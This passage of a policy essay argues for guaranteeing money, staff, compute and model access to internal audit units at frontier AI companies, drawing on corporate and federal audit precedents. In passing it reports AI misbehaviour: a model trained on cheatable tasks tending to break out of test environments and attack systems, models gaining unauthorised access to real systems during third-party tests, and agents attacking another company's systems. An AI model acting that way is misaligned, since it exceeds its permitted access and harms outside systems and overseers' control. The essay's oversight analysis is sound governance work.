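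None of these studies shows that the committees caused the spending. A company that discovers a manager has been stealing may respond by appointing more careful directors, holding more committee meetings and hiring more internal auditors. Researchers would then see frequent meetings alongside a large budget even if the meetings had no effect on it. Controlling for size and industry does not remove this problem, because neither shows whether a theft occurred.

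Causation can also go in the opposite direction, since a large unit produces more reports and a committee needs more meetings to discuss them. An influential chief audit executive may both win a bigger budget and persuade the committee to review it each year.

A better study would follow companies that moved budget approval from the chief financial officer to the audit committee, and compare them with similar companies that did not. Researchers could also use the proposed NYSE change to compare companies that listed shortly before and after it. That would show how much companies spend on internal audit when it is not required, but not how much difference the committee makes.

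### Where committee control breaks down

An audit committee usually knows less about the company than the managers do. The SEC acknowledged in 2003 that audit committees have to rely on management for some of their information about financial reporting. Managers also supply much of the information about costs and risks for the internal audit budget. If a shortage of money prevents the auditors from assessing every risk themselves, they may have to rely more on the risk assessments of the managers they audit, while having less capacity to check those managers.

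Under the IIA's Standards, the chief audit executive also coordinates communications to the board with senior management. This is sensible when it corrects mistakes, but it gives executives a chance to soften a complaint about funding before the directors hear it. The main protection against this is private meetings between the committee and the chief audit executive. The IIA recommends holding them at least once a year and calls quarterly meetings a leading practice.

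Company-wide savings targets can reduce the budget before the committee sees it. Suppose internal audit spent $6 million last year and needs $6.6 million for next year's plan. The chief financial officer tells every department to submit a budget 10% below last year's, so the chief audit executive submits $5.4 million. The committee sees a modest cut of $600,000, in line with other departments, but the budget is $1.2 million less than the plan requires.

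An equal cut can be reasonable, since a company that has sold half its business probably has less to audit. But layoffs and rushed reorganisations can weaken controls, for instance when one person takes over two jobs that the company used to keep separate. A committee could handle this by asking for the original $6.6 million estimate, the final figure and the number of vacant posts.

Finally, a committee may not want to challenge the chief executive. The NYSE tries to prevent this by having independent directors choose or recommend the board's nominees. A chief executive can still suggest friendly candidates, and even a director with no financial tie to the company may be reluctant to oppose the person who recommended them.

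The protection is weaker when one person or group holds more than half the votes. The exchange exempts such a company from the rules requiring a majority of independent directors and an independent nominating committee. Its audit committee must still be independent, but a founder who runs the company and controls most of the votes can usually replace directors who insist on a larger audit budget.

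## Guaranteeing the resources of an audit unit in an AI company

To test models, internal auditors at an AI company need money, computing power, and access to models the company has not released. Getting all the money they ask for does not guarantee the other two, and the company's researchers want the computing power for their own work.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced general-purpose models, should have an internal audit unit that reports to the board. The auditors would tell the board how far to trust the estimates of risk it receives from the chief risk officer.

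Much of the auditors' work would be checking the company's own tests. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, but the testers are often the people who built the model and want to release it. Auditors could look for capabilities that nobody had tested for and challenge convenient readings of the results. They could also check whether the company follows its safety framework, the policy that sets out the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all committed the companies to pause if safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be so expensive that the people involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate.

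No frontier developer seemed to have such a unit when Schuett revised the article in 2024. That finding is based on public information, and a company may have had a unit it did not disclose or called something else. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) likewise found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' overall governance or their compliance with their safety frameworks.

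In September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which each company promises to "empower an internal team" to check its controls, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The promise does not specify who leads these teams, how many people they have or how much they can spend.

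### Staff, compute and unreleased models

Gomez and colleagues divide the possible audits into three levels, which differ a great deal in what they cost:

| Level | What the auditors check | Cost | How quickly findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, and whether safeguards block harmful output | High | Quickly |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, incident response and protection against theft of the model | Medium | Less quickly |
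| Governance | Who decides on a release, and whether warnings reach the board | Low | Slowly |

An audit unit short of resources could keep producing as many reports by doing fewer model audits and more governance audits, which rely mainly on interviews and documents. The reports might look thorough and still miss a technical failure. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a US credit-reporting company. In 2017 it had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it had not fixed known software flaws that attackers then used.

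Model audits can require a lot of compute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that an auditor might want to repeat. The company suspected that flawed training tasks, which let a model earn a reward by cheating, could make a model more willing to cause harm. It trained a large model on 80 such tasks and then put it in simulated situations, where the model showed a tendency to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. An auditor could not have found this by questioning a finished model, because the experiment required the company's own model and training tasks, and enough compute for further training.

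Auditors also need the right version of a model. Anthropic's public models have filters that block prohibited uses, such as writing malware. The company gives some outside testers versions with fewer safeguards so they can measure what the model can do. An auditor with only the public version would learn how well the filters work, but perhaps not what the model could do for someone who got past them.

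Extra money would not easily solve these problems. An auditor can rent compute from a cloud provider, but the company has good security reasons to keep an unreleased model on its own systems. The unit would therefore depend on the company for compute and models, much as a federal IG depends on the agency it audits for records and often for security clearances.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. Schuett noted that few candidates know both AI and internal audit, and suggested training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in audit. The company's research teams want the same AI specialists. If the unit recruits them from the company's safety teams, they may have to audit controls they recently helped design, so Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period.

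Anthropic's account shows what can happen when the number of reviewers does not keep up with the work. By spring 2026 the company was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide what to do about each task that the automated checks flagged, and problems arose faster than the company could fix them. In April it froze changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. These reviewers were not internal auditors, but an audit unit with a fixed staff would face the same difficulty if the number of models and training tasks kept growing.

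### Rules on audits and rules on resources

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring companies to fund an internal auditor. AI companies can voluntarily sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In Commitment 8, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories promise "appropriate resources" for those responsible for managing systemic risk, which is large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to the institute's summary of the detailed measures in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), these responsibilities include assurance, which is the work of an internal auditor, and the people who hold them should receive staff, money, computing power and access to information.

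An internal audit unit could therefore cite the code when it requests compute or money. But the code lets the company choose who provides the assurance, including an outside firm. It also sets no amounts. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines "appropriate" in its glossary as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. This is about as vague as the "reasonable costs" that the Federal Housing Finance Agency may recover for its inspector general, so a company could halve its auditors' request and argue that the reduced amount was appropriate.

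The code's record-keeping rules may help more. Signatories must record key decisions about how they assess and reduce systemic risk, and show these records on request to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these companies. Refusing to give the auditors compute for a safety test is arguably such a decision. The AI Office would still have to know to ask, and Congress has the same problem with an IG who may not volunteer a request for money.

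Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor may have no financial interest in the company apart from its fee, which cannot depend on the result.

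These provisions protect the outside auditor's access and independence, but they do not give an internal audit unit a budget, staff or compute. The Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal governance, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A company that wrote its internal auditors' staffing and compute into that framework would give the outside auditor specific figures to check.

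Other American proposals also concern outside reviewers. As introduced in California in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, and SB 813 would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would license organisations to audit large developers. In July 2026, the firm described the Illinois Act as the only US AI law requiring third-party audits.

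The White House accord covers internal auditors. Each company also promises to work with an outside auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee receive reports from both the internal team and the outsider. But the accord is voluntary, and it names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could claim to have empowered its internal team by giving it a new reporting line but no additional staff. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) describes a single page of commitments, which leaves little room for details about resources.

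### OpenAI's pledge of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved the team. That month the journalist Jeremy Kahn, citing people familiar with the team, reported that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

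OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Leike's resignation by agreeing that the company had a lot more to do on safety. In August 2024 he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This was different from the promise of July 2023, though he presented it as the same one. A company-wide total can include work that product teams would have done anyway, such as building filters for a new model, and it doesn't guarantee any particular team a share.

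The original promise was also hard to measure. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the year it makes such a pledge, and its supply doubles every year. If the pledge means 20 units spread over four years, the team gets 5 units a year, which is about 0.6% of the company's 800 units in the fourth year. If it means 20 units every year, the team's share in the fourth year is 2.5%. A team leader and a chief executive could each choose the reading that suited them, and nobody outside the company could check either without a record of how much compute each team had used.

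OpenAI has since adopted a more definite rule for a different purpose. After its agents attacked another company's systems in 2026, it introduced monitoring tools meant to alert its safety and security teams to worrying model activity within 30 minutes. If the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time, the tools trigger an automatic pause, according to Fortune (2026). An AI company could protect its audit unit's compute in a similar way by attaching an automatic consequence to any failure to deliver it.

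### Engineers reassigned at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August 2026 that it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The moves were part of an effort that began in early April, when its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers also paused their usual work to help, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back, and most had done so by early summer.

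Management can provide resources much faster than a budget process can. An inspector general who noticed a new danger in April might wait more than a year for an appropriation to pay for extra staff. A guarantee of auditors' resources should leave management free to give them more in an emergency.

However, the people who granted these resources could also take them back, and they chose what the engineers would work on. Anthropic acknowledges that the work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. In July the company reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during third-party tests, because someone had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic maintains that its internal security did not contribute to these incidents. An audit unit that chose its own subjects might have examined the third-party tests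 earlier, though it might have missed them too.

The reassigned engineers were also strengthening controls, not auditing them. A company could spend heavily on security and still have nobody independent to check whether the new controls worked.

### The budget and the original request

An AI company could start by having the audit committee of its board approve the audit unit's budget. The chief audit executive would send the request for money, posts, compute and model access directly to the committee, so that other executives could not change it first, for example to meet a company-wide savings target. The company would then have to provide whatever the committee approved, as US law already requires listed companies to do for the outside auditor's fee.

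On the same day, the chief audit executive would send the request to an outside body, such as a regulator or the auditor that Illinois law requires. Direct delivery avoids a weakness of the federal rule, which depends on the President to publish an IG's request. That has not always happened. Direct delivery also makes a "substantially inhibit" test unnecessary, since the outside body would see every reduction and could ask about a small one that looked important.

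Disclosure alone would probably not raise the budget, judging by how little it seems to have helped federal IGs. The request would be more useful as a baseline if the company also had to report each quarter how many posts it had filled and how much compute it had delivered. The outside body could then tell whether the unit had asked for too little or had never received what the committee approved.

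A full budget request might reveal the names and capabilities of unreleased models, so the recipient would need a duty of confidentiality. The company could still publish the totals for staff positions, compute and money, since a competitor would learn very little from them.

### Money paid in advance

Congress learned of the deep cut to the Federal Housing Finance Agency's IG only a day before it took effect. An audit unit could get more warning if the company kept a year of the unit's budget in a trust and topped it up every quarter. If the company missed a payment, the trustee would tell the audit committee and the outside body, and the unit would still have enough money for about nine months.

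The trust would cover salaries, training, outside specialists and legal advice. The company could not take the money back or attach conditions to it after a critical report. It could still let the balance run down, as Meta can with its Oversight Board's trust. A contract that required quarterly payments for as long as the company trained frontier models would reduce that risk, because the trustee could sue over a missed payment.

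A trust is much less useful for compute. The trustee could pay for cloud computing, which would be enough to analyse logs or test a model that anyone can download. But the trustee could not buy time to run an unreleased model on the company's own clusters unless the company agreed to sell that time.

### A compute quota with an independent log

The quota should therefore oblige the company to deliver compute, measured in hours on a stated type of chip. A fixed number of hours loses value as models grow, and a percentage of the company's compute is hard to check without knowing the total. The company could promise the larger of the two, for example 500,000 chip-hours a month or 1% of the compute it used in the previous quarter.

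The computing hours also have to be usable. A company could technically deliver them on obsolete chips, interrupt the auditors' jobs whenever researchers were busy, or provide all the hours in the last week before a release. The agreement would need to set the priority of the auditors' jobs and a maximum wait. It should also name the models the auditors can test, including versions without safeguards, and say how long before release they get access.

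Someone who does not compete for compute should keep the log of its use. Large clusters already use scheduling software that records which jobs ran, for whom and for how long. The software could send a copy of the log to the audit committee's staff or the outside auditor, who would compare it with the audit unit's own records. If only the research division kept the log, the audit unit would be relying on its main rival for compute to report a shortage.

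OMB could keep CIGIE from using its money by doing nothing. An automatic remedy would prevent an AI company from withholding compute from its auditors in the same way. If the company delivered 100,000 fewer compute hours than it owed in one month, the scheduler would reserve that many extra hours for the auditors the next month, ahead of the company's largest training run. Unused hours would lapse only if the company had offered them on the agreed terms, so it could not delay delivery until the quota expired.

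The company could also promise not to release a model until the auditors had received the hours reserved for auditing it. This would give product teams a reason to want the audit to start early. The release should depend on the auditors receiving those hours, not on their approval, because a unit that decided whether the company could release a model would be taking part in a decision it is supposed to audit.

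### Hiring, pay and access

Federal inspectors general found that a hiring freeze can shrink an office even when its budget is intact. The audit committee should therefore approve a number of posts as well as a budget, and let the chief audit executive fill those posts during a company-wide freeze. The unit would also need its own recruiter, or a deadline for the company's personnel department to process an offer. Otherwise managers could comply with the exemption and still leave applications unanswered for months.

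The unit also has to pay enough to attract people whom the research teams want. If it matches their pay with company shares, its auditors will profit from successful releases that they might need to criticise. Cash bonuses would reduce this conflict, but they could be expensive when the share price is rising quickly. The audit committee should decide how to pay the auditors, because a chief executive who set their pay could weaken the unit without cutting any posts.

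The unit also needs some protection against losing staff. To avoid losses like those from the federal deferred resignation programme, a company should not include the unit in a general buyout unless the chief audit executive agrees. A research team that recruits an auditor could be required to wait until the current audit is over. A permanent ban on transfers would be a mistake, since good candidates might refuse to join a unit they could never leave.

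Access to systems is a company auditor's equivalent of a security clearance. An auditor whose account stops working can do little, even with a full salary. But auditors with broad access are a security risk, so the security team must be able to suspend an account at once if it suspects theft. The team could be required to give the chair of the audit committee its reasons the same day, and to restore access within a week unless the chair agrees to a longer suspension.

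### Who could enforce the guarantee

| Enforcer | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Board or audit committee | Order executives to deliver compute, fill posts and restore access | It may defer to a founder or chief executive |
| Regulator | Demand records and seek penalties where the law allows | It may act slowly, and its priorities can change with the government |
| Insurer | Raise the price of cover, or refuse it, if the unit lacks resources | It cares mainly about losses that it would have to pay for |
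| Outside trustee | Hold the money and sue over missed payments | It has no control over the company's computers or staff |

The board is best placed to enforce the compute quota and the hiring authority because it can act within days. A regulator is better placed to check whether the company keeps its records honestly. Under the Illinois Act, it seems only the state's attorney general could seek civil penalties, so a chief audit executive who lacked staff could not sue on the unit's behalf.

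An insurer of the company's directors has money at stake and could ask for the compute log before renewing a policy. But the worst harm from an AI model might far exceed the limit of any policy, and the insurer would have no financial reason to care about harm above that limit. Cancelling the cover would also be a crude response to the audit unit being a few auditors short.

The trustee's contract could require the company to pay a penalty for every chip-hour it failed to deliver. If the penalty were lower than the value of the hours to the research division, executives might choose to pay it and keep the hours. A high penalty would be more effective, but the company would have to agree to it before any dispute began.

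### An invented example

Suppose the audit committee of an AI company approves a one-year budget of $45 million for its audit unit. The company, its plan and the figures are invented. The budget consists of $30 million for 60 posts at $500,000 each, $12 million for 6 million chip-hours at $2 an hour, and $3 million for other costs. The plan has 20 audits, each taking three people a full year. Eight are model audits that need 750,000 chip-hours each, and the other 12 examine systems and governance and need almost no compute.

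The company fills 42 of the 60 posts and delivers 3 million chip-hours, half of the compute it promised. The unit has enough staff to complete 14 audits but enough compute for only four model audits, so it does those four and ten audits of other kinds.

| | Approved | Delivered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| Chip-hours | 6 million | 3 million | 50% |
| Spending | $45 million | $30 million | 67% |
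| Model audits | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| System and governance audits | 12 | 10 | 83% |

The unit did only half of the model audits, which may be the ones that matter most before a release, but neither its spending nor its total number of completed audits would show this. A finance report would show that it had spent only two thirds of its budget, and the chief financial officer might reasonably ask whether it had requested too much. The audit committee could see that it had completed 14 of 20 audits, which sounds tolerable.

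Filling the 18 vacancies would raise the total to 16 audits but add no model audits, and 12 of the 60 people would have no planned audit to do. Delivering the missing compute instead would leave the total at 14 but let the unit complete all eight model audits.

Money in a trust could pay for some of the missing audits. If outside specialists cost $750,000 each per year, the unit could hire six for $4.5 million, half of the $9 million in unspent salaries, and complete the two missing system and governance audits. The four missing model audits would remain undone, because the company would not send its unreleased models to a cloud provider.

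The log would have shown the shortage long before anyone wrote an annual report. The company owed 500,000 chip-hours a month and delivered 250,000, so by the end of March the unit was 750,000 hours short, enough for one model audit. With the automatic remedy, the scheduler would have reserved January's missing 250,000 hours for February.

### Cost and duplication

Executives could object that this costs too much. In the invented example, 6 million chip-hours equals about 685 chips running all year. A company with 100,000 chips would give up about 0.7% of its compute, and $45 million would be a small expense for a company that could afford so many chips. A smaller developer might have more trouble paying.

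The loss of specialists is harder to justify. If the unit recruited 60 people from the company's safety teams, it might do more harm than good, because it would move them from building safeguards to reporting missing ones. But many of the auditors do not need to be AI researchers. Gomez and colleagues point out that ordinary IT and security audit skills transfer well to system audits, and that governance audits need few specialist tools. They favour keeping a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists when needed.

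The unit could also start small. The British bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. An AI company could do the same and guarantee the resources for a few audits at first, as long as the initial amount did not become a limit on later budgets.

Audits can also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett estimates that an internal audit could have added weeks or months. Schuett also argues that rushed releases are expensive, citing a 9% fall in Alphabet's share price after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example gives the argument limited support, because an audit of safety controls might not have caught a factual error in a demonstration. A delay of months is still a drawback, but a company could shorten it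 by giving the auditors access during training instead of just before release.

Some of the unit's work may duplicate outside audits, which Illinois will require each year, and a company might also let outside evaluators work inside its offices. Directors who receive too many overlapping reports may stop reading them carefully. But outside reviewers often see less than staff do. When the research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers about its assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence, according to Gomez and colleagues. Anthropic also paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the 2026 incidents. The pause was sensible, but it showed that the company could stop outsiders' work when people most wanted an independent opinion.

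The case for a large internal audit unit would be weaker if outside evaluators worked inside the company, with their own pay and a guaranteed share of its compute. The evaluators could test the models, while a smaller internal unit examined systems and governance and checked whether managers had fixed earlier problems. Both groups would need compute, and a single log could cover both.

### Capture and founder control

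The company may also gain influence over the outside body. A trustee who hopes for reappointment may not want to sue the company, an insurer may not want to lose a large customer, and a regulator may come to share the industry's view of what is reasonable. The UN's audit committee took general budget cuts into account when it judged whether the auditors had enough money, though it may have done so without anyone acting improperly.

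The EU code requires an "independent external" party to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A trustee whose income came mainly from the company's fees would probably fail this test. The Illinois law is more practical because it allows payment for the audit but no other financial interest. A company could reduce the remaining risk by appointing the trustee for a single fixed term and paying the whole fee at the start. It could also send the log and the original request to a different body, so that one captured institution could not hide a shortage.

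Founder control is a more serious difficulty because several parts of the guarantee depend on the board. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, but he returned within days and some of the directors who had voted against him had to resign. An audit committee that ordered a popular chief executive to hand over compute before an important release might also be unable to make its decision last.

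Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove some of the company's directors, could partly protect an audit unit's budget. Directors who do not owe their seats to the founders may find it easier to insist on that budget. They still depend on executives to carry out the decision, and the trust would have to be willing to support them in a dispute.

At a company whose founder can replace the board, the prepaid money would keep the auditors employed for a while, and the outside copy of the log would show how much compute the founder had refused them. But neither measure would force the founder to provide that compute. A legislature could do so by requiring frontier developers to provide whatever resources, including compute, an independent audit committee approved for internal audit. The accord's signatories agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or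 regulations", but their steps do not include a budget or a compute quota for the internal team.
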